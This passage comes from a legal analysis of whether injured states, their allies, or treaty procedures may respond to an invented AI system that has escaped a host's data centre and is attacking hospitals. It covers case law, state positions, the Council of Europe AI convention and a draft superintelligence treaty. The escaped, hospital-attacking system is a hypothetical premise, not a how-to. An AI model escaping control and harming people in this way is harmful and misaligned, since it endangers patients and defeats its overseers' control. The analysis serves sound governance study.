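Austria says a request from the injured state strengthens the case for acting, but it bases its position on obligations owed to all states. It also thinks cyber activities will rarely breach such an obligation. So at most three governments have said in these statements that a third state could act on behalf of the injured state over a failure of due diligence.

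Specialists also interpret the statements differently. Jackson and Paddeu list Canada and France among the states that reject countermeasures to enforce obligations owed to all. Delerue thinks that the two states' statements on cyberspace address help for a victim state and do not rule out countermeasures to enforce obligations owed to all.

Six of the 11 states belong to NATO. Estonia and Poland support some form of these countermeasures, France and Canada reject using them to help a victim, and Denmark and the United Kingdom have not committed themselves. Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu's 2026 comparison covers 27 NATO members, so at least 21 had not taken a side in a national position by June 2025. The EU's 2024 declaration doesn't address the question either, which is unsurprising because France and Estonia both had to agree to it.

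None of the 11 is in Africa or Asia, and Delerue finds no approach that states generally accept. He also notes that no state has publicly justified a cyber operation as a countermeasure of any kind. A rule of customary international law requires state practice as well as statements, and states' statements on this question conflict.

### What the Nicaragua judgment decided

The main judicial authority against Estonia's position is the ICJ's 1986 judgment on US support for the contras, who were rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The United States had also mined Nicaragua's ports and attacked its oil installations. It said that it was defending El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica. The Court accepted that arms had reached rebels in El Salvador from Nicaragua, and that Nicaraguan forces had crossed into Honduras and Costa Rica, but it rejected the US claim of collective self-defence.

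Supplying arms was not an armed attack, and the victims had not asked for help in time. El Salvador asked only after the American operations had begun, in some cases as much as three years later, and the Court found no request from Honduras or Costa Rica.

The Court then said that even if Nicaragua had done everything the United States alleged, its acts "could only have justified proportionate counter-measures" by the three victims. They could not justify countermeasures by the United States, "and particularly could not justify intervention involving the use of force". Most of the Tallinn Manual 2.0's experts relied on this passage when they rejected countermeasures on another state's behalf.

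Schmitt and Watts read the passage narrowly. They say the case involved force and victims that had not asked for help, so the Court did not decide whether a state may take peaceful countermeasures at a victim's request. According to Delerue, James Crawford also thought that a request might have changed the result.

Their point about force is weak, because the Court's word "particularly" implies that force made the intervention worse, but that the United States could not have taken peaceful countermeasures either. Their point about the request is stronger, because the Court was not deciding a case in which a victim had asked for peaceful help.

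Schmitt and Watts also cite an earlier passage, in which the Court wrote that a third state "might have been permitted to intervene" under a right similar to collective self-defence. That passage gives them little support, because the Court was describing a possible argument that it then rejected.

The case also illustrates the abuse that opponents fear, since the United States, a powerful state, claimed to act for neighbours that had not asked it to. Supporters of Estonia's rule can reply that requiring a prior request would also have stopped the United States.

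### The case for acting at the victim's request

Schmitt wrote in 2014 that collective countermeasures were unlawful. He says that growing threats and discussions with officials in many countries have since changed his mind.

He and Watts trace the dispute to two views of international law. On the older view, a breach concerns only the state that committed it and the state whose rights it violated. The ICJ followed this view in 1966 when it dismissed claims by Ethiopia and Liberia over South Africa's rule in what is now Namibia, including apartheid, because neither applicant had a legal right of its own at stake. On the newer view, other states also have an interest in seeing the law obeyed. The Court encouraged this view in 1970, when it recognised obligations owed to all states.

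Schmitt and Watts say that the law on collective countermeasures is unsettled, and that when a customary rule is unclear, each state may interpret it in good faith and in line with its purpose. Countermeasures exist to give states a remedy and to discourage breaches. In 2017 the US director of national intelligence estimated that more than 30 states were developing offensive cyber capabilities, which leaves most states without them. A rule that keeps those states from getting help would often leave them with no effective remedy.

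Barring allies from taking countermeasures might also encourage worse behaviour. Corn and Jensen warn that a victim with little cyber capability might exaggerate an incident and call it an armed attack, because it could then respond with conventional forces, which may be relatively stronger. Schmitt and Watts add that its allies could then use force too. The victim and its allies might instead claim that their joint operation was only retorsion, which breaks no rule, but they would then find it hard to complain when another state did the same to them.

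Schmitt and Watts also give the example of NotPetya, destructive software that spread from Ukraine around the world in 2017 and that they attribute to Russia. Such an attack could seriously damage a country without Russia breaching any obligation owed to that country. Its government could then respond only with retorsion, unless it was allowed to help Ukraine by taking countermeasures.

Dias comes to the opposite conclusion. She treats countermeasures in support of an injured state as a separate category from those in the general interest, and finds too little practice and too few supporting statements to show that custom permits them.

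Schmitt and Watts's conclusion that such countermeasures are lawful also does not follow from their premise that the law is unsettled. Disabling the data centre would breach the third state's obligation to respect the host's sovereignty, and a state that pleads an excuse has to prove it. If the law is unsettled, the third state cannot show that it has an excuse. Schmitt and Watts's method also lets every state interpret the unclear rule for itself, so the host may adopt France's interpretation as freely as the third state adopts Estonia's.

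It is also doubtful that this is only interpretation. The established right to take countermeasures belongs to the injured state, so giving it to another state looks more like making a new rule. Schmitt and Watts accept that a new rule would need public practice that does not exist.

Supporters of countermeasures by allies often compare them with self-defence. It seems odd that an ally may bomb an attacker to stop a very serious attack but may not switch off a server to stop a lesser one. Jackson and Paddeu reject the analogy. Article 51 of the UN Charter expressly provides for collective self-defence and requires states to report it to the Security Council immediately, whereas no treaty of similar reach allows or supervises collective countermeasures. Defenders of France's rule can also argue that the risk of drawing more countries into a dispute may be worth taking only when the harm is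 grave.

France's position is the better-supported account of existing law, but Estonia's rule is attractive as policy when a victim has clearly asked for help, the evidence is good and the operation is a brief shutdown.

### Whose act is it?

An ally can help without taking a countermeasure of its own. Jackson and Paddeu distinguish five forms of collaboration. They conclude that all five are lawful if the ally has its own right to take countermeasures, for example because the same breach also injured it. They concentrate on allies without that right, which is the third state's position.

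In coordinated separate action, an injured state and a third state agree on a plan and each carries out its own part. Each is responsible for its own conduct, so the third state needs a legal basis for everything it does. It may stop voluntary aid to the host on the day the injured state freezes the host's assets, because stopping such aid is retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act. It may not suspend its own air services agreement with the host, because the injured state's right to take countermeasures does not extend to the third state.

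A state may second, or lend, officials to another state. Under Article 6 of the ILC Articles, their conduct counts as the borrowing state's if they exercise its governmental authority and work under its exclusive direction and control. French and Spanish judges, for example, used to sit in Andorran courts. In 1992 the European Court of Human Rights held that France and Spain were not responsible for those courts' decisions, because the judges sat as members of Andorran courts and neither country supervised them.

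If the third state lends specialists on these terms, the shutdown is the injured state's act and is lawful if the injured state meets the conditions for countermeasures. But exclusive control is a strict requirement. If the specialists' home agency must approve each step, or can order them to stop, it has not handed over control. Lending the specialists is also a form of aid, which the third state must be able to justify.

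If officials of the injured state and a third state carry out a shutdown together, it is the act of both states. The injured state may have an excuse that the third state lacks, so the shutdown can be lawful for the injured state but unlawful for the third state. The host state would not have to sue both. In 1992, the ICJ let Nauru bring a claim against Australia alone over the mining of its phosphate, although Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had administered Nauru jointly.

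The third state might aid the injured state by supplying intelligence, money or software, while the injured state decides on the shutdown and carries it out. The shutdown is then the injured state's act, and the third state is responsible only for its help. Under Article 16 of the ILC Articles, a state that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible for that help if it knows the circumstances that make the act wrongful and the act would also be wrongful if the helper committed it. The ICJ treated this rule as customary law in 2007.

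The simplest argument for the helping state is that a valid countermeasure is not wrongful, so there is no wrongful act to assist. Jackson and Paddeu find it plausible that such help is lawful, but see objections in principle. A countermeasure conflicts with a rule that remains in force, and the law may only tolerate it because the injured state has few other ways to enforce its rights. If so, an ally that the breach did not harm cannot claim the same tolerance.

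The argument that assisting with a countermeasure is lawful seems stronger, because Article 16 applies only to assistance with a wrongful act, and a valid countermeasure is not wrongful. Canada's position also supports this argument. Canada rejects collective countermeasures but says that a state may assist an injured state that asks for help, for instance because it lacks enough technical or legal expertise, as long as the injured state alone decides how to respond.

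In a **proxy countermeasure**, the third state carries out the shutdown at the injured state's request and on its behalf. The shutdown is still the third state's own act, despite the request, because the cyber unit remains an organ of the third state. The injured state also cannot release the third state from a duty owed to the host. Jackson and Paddeu conclude that proxy countermeasures have no basis in current law. Estonia and Costa Rica support this form of countermeasure, and it is the one the injured state in the example most needs.

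### What the third state could do on day 5

The third state can safely share intelligence it already has, such as the data centre's location and the times of the attacks. This might help the injured state prove that the host knew about the system and avoid disabling the wrong machines. Collecting new intelligence from inside the data centre is riskier. If the French and African Union view of sovereignty is right, the third state would breach its own obligation as soon as it entered without permission, even if the injured state could lawfully carry out the same search.

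Lending software is probably lawful if the injured state's shutdown is lawful. It also gives the third state some protection if the host turns out to be innocent. The injured state is then responsible for the shutdown even if it acted in good faith, but the third state is responsible for its aid only if it knew the circumstances that made the shutdown wrongful. If the third state ran the operation itself, an honest mistake would be no defence, even on Estonia's view of the law.

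But the injured state has to learn to use the software. Suppose this takes two days, while the number of infected hospital computers keeps doubling every 12 hours. The number would double four times, from 32,000 to 512,000. Even if the outbreak slowed before then, the delay could do a lot of damage.

Seconded specialists could shorten the delay to hours. Before the operation starts, the two governments should agree in writing that the specialists take orders only from the injured state and that their home agency has no veto. An intelligence service may be reluctant to give up control over its people and methods. If it keeps control, the third state should assume that the operation will count as its own act or as a joint one.

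If the third state decides to disable the data centre itself, it should first get a clear request from the injured state, because the lack of one counted against the United States in 1986. The injured state should already have made its demand to the host, and the shutdown should be proportionate to the injured state's loss, since the third state has none. Even then, the third state would be relying on a right that at most three governments have endorsed in their positions on cyberspace and that France and Canada reject.

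A third state that shares Britain's view of sovereignty could instead argue that a shutdown without coercion or physical damage breaks no rule, so the state doesn't need to justify it as a countermeasure or have a request from the injured state.

The same kinds of help can be unlawful if the host has not broken the law. A third state that knows the host is unaware of the system, or is already doing all it reasonably can to stop it, also knows the facts that make the injured state's shutdown wrongful. If the third state lends software for the shutdown, it could be responsible under Article 16. It would do better to send intelligence or engineers to the host, with the host's consent. It could do the same if the system has escaped but not yet caused harm.

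## Would an AI treaty's own enforcement rules replace countermeasures?

In the invented example, no AI treaty binds the host and the injured state, so the general rules on countermeasures apply. If both had joined a treaty with its own procedure for handling violations, the injured state might have to use that procedure instead of acting against the host's data centre and bank accounts.

The principle behind this is lex specialis (Latin for "special law"), under which a special rule displaces the general rule on the same matter. The International Law Commission included it in Article 55, which says the general rules do not apply "where and to the extent that" special rules govern state responsibility. According to the commentary, the special rule displaces the general one only if the two actually conflict or the states that agreed the special rule evidently meant to exclude the general one.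 *State responsibility*, a textbook chapter, likewise says that a treaty's "tailor-made" system should prevail where the two conflict. An AI treaty that only set up a complaints committee would therefore probably leave countermeasures available.

Under the narrower rule in Article 50(2)(a) of the ILC Articles, a state that takes countermeasures must still respect any dispute settlement procedure that applies between it and the responsible state. The injured state could freeze the host's assets, for example, but could not refuse to appear before a court that both had agreed to use. The ICJ gave the reason in a 1972 case between India and Pakistan over flights. If a state could suspend the clause that sends a dispute to judges, nobody could test whether the suspension was lawful.

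The two Articles overlap when a treaty makes its own procedure the only remedy its parties may use. A party then cannot both follow the procedure and take countermeasures over the same breach.

### How far existing treaties exclude self-help

A self-contained regime is lawyers' term for a treaty system with its own complete set of remedies. European Union law comes closest to being one. In 1964 Belgium and Luxembourg defended an illegal charge on dairy imports by arguing that the Community's institutions had broken the treaty first. The European Court of Justice ruled that member states may not take the law into their own hands. Member states give up self-help in exchange for a court that all of them must accept and that can now fine governments.

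The WTO allows retaliation but controls it. A member that believes another has broken a WTO agreement must bring a complaint, and may not decide for itself that a breach has occurred. If it wins and the other member does not comply, it can ask for authorisation to suspend trade concessions, up to the value of the trade it has lost. The complainant normally has to allow 60 days for talks before a panel is set up, panels are supposed to take about six months, and the loser may get another 15 months to comply. These delays may be tolerable in a tariff dispute, but they would be too long if an AI system were attacking hospitals.

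The WTO's exclusion of self-help plainly covers responses to breaches of WTO agreements. Lawyers disagree about whether it also covers a state that suspends its trade commitments in response to some other wrong, such as a host state's failure to stop a cyberattack. WTO rules neither expressly prohibit such a suspension nor list countermeasures among the permitted exceptions, and a panel might refuse to consider countermeasures as a defence.

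The best-known statement about self-contained regimes comes from the International Court of Justice's 1980 judgment on the hostages at the US embassy, *United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff in Tehran*. Iran had written to the Court about 25 years of American interference, including the 1953 coup. The Court held that these complaints, even if true, could not justify holding diplomats, because diplomatic law already lets a host country expel envoys who spy or meddle, or break off relations. The Court called diplomatic law a "self-contained regime" and considered its remedies fully effective.

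That ruling, which is often read too broadly, prevents a state from taking countermeasures against diplomats and embassies. It does not prevent a state whose embassy has been seized from taking other measures. The United States had frozen Iranian government assets in November 1979, and the International Court of Justice did not suggest that diplomatic law prohibited this. The Court was more critical of the failed military rescue of April 1980, in which eight American servicemen died, according to E-International Relations. It had already ordered Iran to release the hostages while the case continued. The judges did not rule on whether the rescue was lawful, but they said that such an operation tended to undermine respect for the judicial process.

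Expelling a diplomat works almost at once and needs nobody's permission, so a state loses little by giving up other responses. An AI treaty would need a similarly quick remedy before its parties could safely give up countermeasures.

Arms treaties usually leave more room for self-help. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party must answer another's request for clarification within ten days. The Convention's governing bodies can suspend a violator's rights, recommend collective measures and refer grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. In 2021 the parties suspended Syria's voting rights after investigators found that its air force had used chemical weapons. The Convention does not say that these are the only permitted responses, and it requires collective measures to conform with international law, which suggests the general rules still apply.

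The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites and reports violations to the Security Council. An opposition group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant in August 2002, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, and the Council imposed sanctions in December 2006. In 2012 the EU went beyond the Council's sanctions by banning Iranian oil and freezing the assets of Iran's central bank, so it apparently did not regard the IAEA and Security Council procedure as exclusive. But the EU did not formally call these measures countermeasures, and the oil ban may have been retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act.

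### The closure of airspace to Qatar

A state that has taken countermeasures may argue that its dispute is too political for a technical treaty body to decide. Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates made this argument after they closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft in June 2017. Qatar had complained to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN aviation agency. The Council hears disputes under the 1944 Chicago Convention.

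The four states defended the closure as a countermeasure against Qatar's alleged support for terrorism. They argued that the Council, a body of 36 member states, could not rule on the flights without also ruling on that allegation, which has nothing to do with aviation. The Council rejected the objection in 2018, and the four states appealed.

The appealing states lost in the International Court of Justice's *Appeal relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84* (2020). SCC Online reports that the Court accepted that a state may invoke countermeasures as a defence, but held that Qatar's complaint was still about the Chicago Convention and that the prospect of this defence did not deprive the Council of jurisdiction. According to the American Society of International Law, the judges unanimously rejected the appeals in this case and a parallel one under a transit agreement,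 and upheld the Council's jurisdiction in both by fifteen votes to one.

The same reasoning would apply to an AI treaty. If the injured state disabled the data centre and the host complained to a treaty body with power to decide such disputes, the injured state could not end the case simply by calling its action a countermeasure. It would have to prove the host's earlier breach, and the body could examine that breach even if it fell outside the treaty.

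The Court did not decide whether the four states' measures were lawful, or suggest that they should have waited for the Council before closing their airspace. The states reopened it in January 2021 as part of a political settlement, three and a half years after the closure and before the Council had ruled on the substance.

### If the treaty's procedure is blocked or too slow

Suppose an AI treaty excludes countermeasures, but the body that should hear the complaint cannot meet. One view is that the parties gave up self-help in return for a working procedure, so the general right to take countermeasures returns if the procedure fails. In 2006, the judge Bruno Simma and the lawyer Dirk Pulkowski treated this fallback as possible, but as a last resort. The Air Services arbitrators had reasoned similarly in 1978. They thought a state loses the right to start countermeasures once a tribunal can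 act, but only to the extent that the tribunal can achieve the countermeasures' purpose.

The opposing view is that a promise to use a treaty's enforcement procedure does not implicitly depend on the procedure working. If each party could decide for itself that the procedure had failed, the treaty would rule out countermeasures only until one party lost patience. States can also renegotiate a defective treaty or leave it.

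In 2000 Mexico asked for a panel under the North American Free Trade Agreement to hear its complaint about access to the American sugar market, but the United States did not appoint its panellists and the panel never sat. Mexico later imposed a tax on sweeteners, which it defended as a countermeasure. The arbitrators in the Archer Daniels Midland case held that the agreement's investment chapter neither provided for countermeasures nor prohibited them, so customary law still applied, though Mexico lost for other reasons. The case helps interpret a treaty that does not mention countermeasures, but it does not decide whether they revive when a treaty excludes them.

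The WTO may eventually provide a clearer test. Its Appellate Body currently cannot hear cases, so a member that loses before a panel can block the winner from getting authorisation to retaliate by appealing. Since 2021, EU law has allowed retaliation in that situation if the other side also refuses alternative arbitration. The retaliation would lack the approval that WTO rules require, so the EU would probably have to defend it under general international law.

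Governments also acted outside a blocked procedure during the hostage crisis. In January 1980 the Soviet Union vetoed Security Council sanctions against Iran, and that May European Community members adopted much of the vetoed package. But the UN Charter does not prohibit states from imposing peaceful sanctions without the Council's approval, so these governments did not have to argue that the veto had revived any right to do so.

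The case for falling back on countermeasures seems strong when the state accused of the breach has blocked the treaty's procedure, because it can hardly insist on a remedy that it has made impossible. A state that blocked its own complaint should not gain a right to countermeasures either. Delay within an agreed time limit does not justify a fallback. If the parties agreed that a treaty body would have five days to respond, they accepted five days of harm in exchange for an independent decision. An injured state could claim on day 6 that the procedure had failed, but not on day 3 merely because the attack was spreading faster than it had expected.

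### What the existing AI convention provides

The Council of Europe's AI convention contains little that could replace countermeasures. Under Article 29, parties are to settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice (Council of Europe, 2024). Each party must set up its own oversight body and report on how it applies the convention, with the first report due within two years. The convention does not create a court or provide for sanctions, and none of its provisions mentions countermeasures.

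If the host and the injured state were parties, they would therefore keep their general rights, although the injured state would also have to seek a settlement. Article 27, however, requires EU members to apply EU rules between themselves on matters that both those rules and the convention cover. The convention also exempts activities to protect national security and excludes national defence entirely, so a host whose army ran the system would not breach it.

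The convention is not yet in force. It takes effect at least three months after five parties have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May. In late September the EU was still the only party to have ratified, according to the Hungarian article *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (Portfolio, 2026). The Dutch treaty database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Overheid.nl) lists Albania, Canada, Israel and Japan among the signatories. Portfolio explains that signatories must already avoid defeating the convention's purpose but do not yet have to carry it out. It cites the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but so far mainly a way for governments to signal support.

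### A draft treaty with its own strike clause

Drafters of stricter AI treaties have borrowed from arms control. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) took principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues produced a much more detailed text for MIRI's Technical Governance Team. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

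Their draft would ban using more than 10<sup>24</sup> basic calculations to train an AI model, and would allow large groups of AI chips only in monitored facilities. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A party that suspects a violation notifies the other party, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. If that does not resolve the matter, the Council can investigate. If it finds a violation, it may call for sanctions, recommend "Protective Actions" or require the violator to give up hardware.

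Under Article XII, Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A party may take them on "credible evidence" that any state or company is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the acting party should first try sanctions or go to the Security Council. It must publish the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions for ending it. Other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

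Protective Actions differ from countermeasures because they can come before any breach and can involve force. The parties' advance permission to each other should be enough to justify a cyber operation below the level of force, because a state may consent to interference with its own computers. It is far less certain to justify airstrikes, because the UN Charter prevails over any conflicting treaty and lawyers doubt how far a state can consent in advance to force that it opposes when the force is used. The African Union's founding treaty lets the union intervene in a member state over genocide, but lawyers still dispute whether the union could use force without the Security Council's approval.

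Scher and colleagues also invoke self-defence and argue that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. But a treaty cannot expand the right of self-defence against a state that has not agreed to it, and many governments reject pre-emptive self-defence altogether.

Under the draft, a surprise inspection needs consensus in the Council, so either leading member, the United States or China, could block one at its own sites. A party can act without a Council finding if it judges that it has "credible evidence". The drafters hope that short deadlines will persuade parties to wait, but they accept that no agreement could stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

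Their agreement might not cover the attack on the hospitals, because it restricts training, research and hardware rather than every harmful use of AI. If the data centre's 20,000 chips were Nvidia H100s, it would have 1,250 times the 16 that the draft allows outside monitored facilities, so leaving it unmonitored would be a clear violation. But if the host had registered the data centre and the operator had trained nothing illegal, the host's failure to stop the attack would breach only its ordinary duty of due diligence. The agreement's remedies would not apply to that breach, and countermeasures would remain available.

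### States outside the treaty

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. India never joined the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, so it did not breach that treaty when it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Other governments could stop aid and refuse exports, but they could not take countermeasures over rules that India had never accepted. Likewise, they could not take countermeasures against a country for breaking the rules of an AI treaty it had not joined.

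Scher and colleagues want Protective Actions to apply to non-members too. Their text can oblige members to tolerate an attack on a non-member's data centre, but it cannot bind the non-member. That country would keep its right to sovereignty, could take countermeasures if it met the conditions, and could defend itself if the operation amounted to an armed attack. The members' plan to deny non-members AI chips has a stronger legal basis, provided it breaks no trade agreement.

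The draft treaty requires a state that wants to leave to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to remove its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. The state remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. Because it accepted those terms when it joined, the remaining members have a better argument for acting against it than against a country that never joined. They would still have to explain why its consent survived its departure, and the limits on force would still apply.

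The Security Council can bind states that haven't joined an AI treaty, because nearly every state belongs to the UN. In 2004 it required all states, including those outside the relevant weapons treaties, to prevent private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It could do the same for dangerous AI. But any of its five permanent members could veto the resolution, including the United States and China, the world's leading AI powers.

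### Three ways to draft the clause

An AI treaty could exclude countermeasures, preserve them, or authorise listed measures after a treaty body has found a violation. The table applies each option to day 5 of the example, assuming that the treaty requires parties to stop AI systems from attacking other countries.

| Clause | Host and injured state are both parties | Host is not a party |
|---|---|---|
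| Exclude countermeasures | The injured state must take its complaint to the treaty body. It may still use retorsion and block traffic on its own networks. | The clause does not protect the host. The injured state may take countermeasures if the host has breached due diligence. |
| Preserve countermeasures | The injured state may take countermeasures under the general rules, while also following any agreed dispute procedure. | The general rules apply, but the injured state cannot rely on the treaty to prove a breach. |
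| Authorise listed measures after a finding | The injured state may disable the data centre if the treaty body has found a violation and authorised this. Otherwise it must wait, unless the treaty provides for emergencies. | A finding may be useful evidence, but it does not bind the host or excuse the shutdown. The general rules apply. |

If the drafters exclude countermeasures, they have to say which ones. The Commission noted that a treaty might rule them out for its own breach or for its whole subject matter. Under the narrower version, the injured state could still freeze the host's assets over the separate breach of due diligence on the same facts. The broader version would prevent that. The drafters should also address suspension for material breach. In its commentary on Article 56, the Commission treats the effects of a breach under treaty law as separate from state responsibility,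 so a ban on countermeasures alone might not stop a party from suspending the treaty.

A treaty that excluded countermeasures would reassure countries that host data centres but could not retaliate against a stronger neighbour. But it would endanger patients unless the treaty body could order the host to disconnect the system within hours. Without that power, the injured state's only legal ground for a remote shutdown might be necessity, which has strict conditions.

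Preserving countermeasures is simpler, and a treaty that did not mention them would probably do so. The treaty would still help the injured state, because a clear duty to stop escaped systems is easier to prove than a customary duty that some governments doubt. But it would leave existing disputes about countermeasures unresolved, including whether they may stop the harm directly and whether the injured state's allies may take them.

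Authorisation could settle both disputes for the treaty's parties. If the host has agreed in advance that a treaty body may authorise any party to disable an escaped system, a third state that has also joined the treaty and has the necessary cyber force could shut it down. Because the authorisation would rest on the host's consent, the treaty could also cover cases where the host is trying and failing to contain the system, or where the system has escaped but has not yet harmed anyone.

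The main problem with relying on a treaty's own enforcement rules is delay. Suppose the injured state complains to the treaty body on day 2, when 500 hospital computers are infected, and the number doubles every 12 hours. A body that ruled within 48 hours could authorise a shutdown on day 4, when 8,000 computers would be infected. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the host five days to provide an explanation, so it could stay silent until day 7, when 512,000 would be infected.

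The best clause would probably require the treaty body's authorisation for countermeasures, but expressly allow ordinary countermeasures if the body has not ruled by a deadline, such as 48 hours. The injured state would then not have to argue about whether the procedure had failed, and a host could not delay countermeasures past the deadline by obstructing it. If the body ruled on time that the host had done nothing wrong, the injured state would have to accept the decision.

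None of these clauses would give the third state a new right against a host that had not joined the treaty. The third state's countermeasures would still be lawful only if Estonia is right that states may take them in support of an injured ally.
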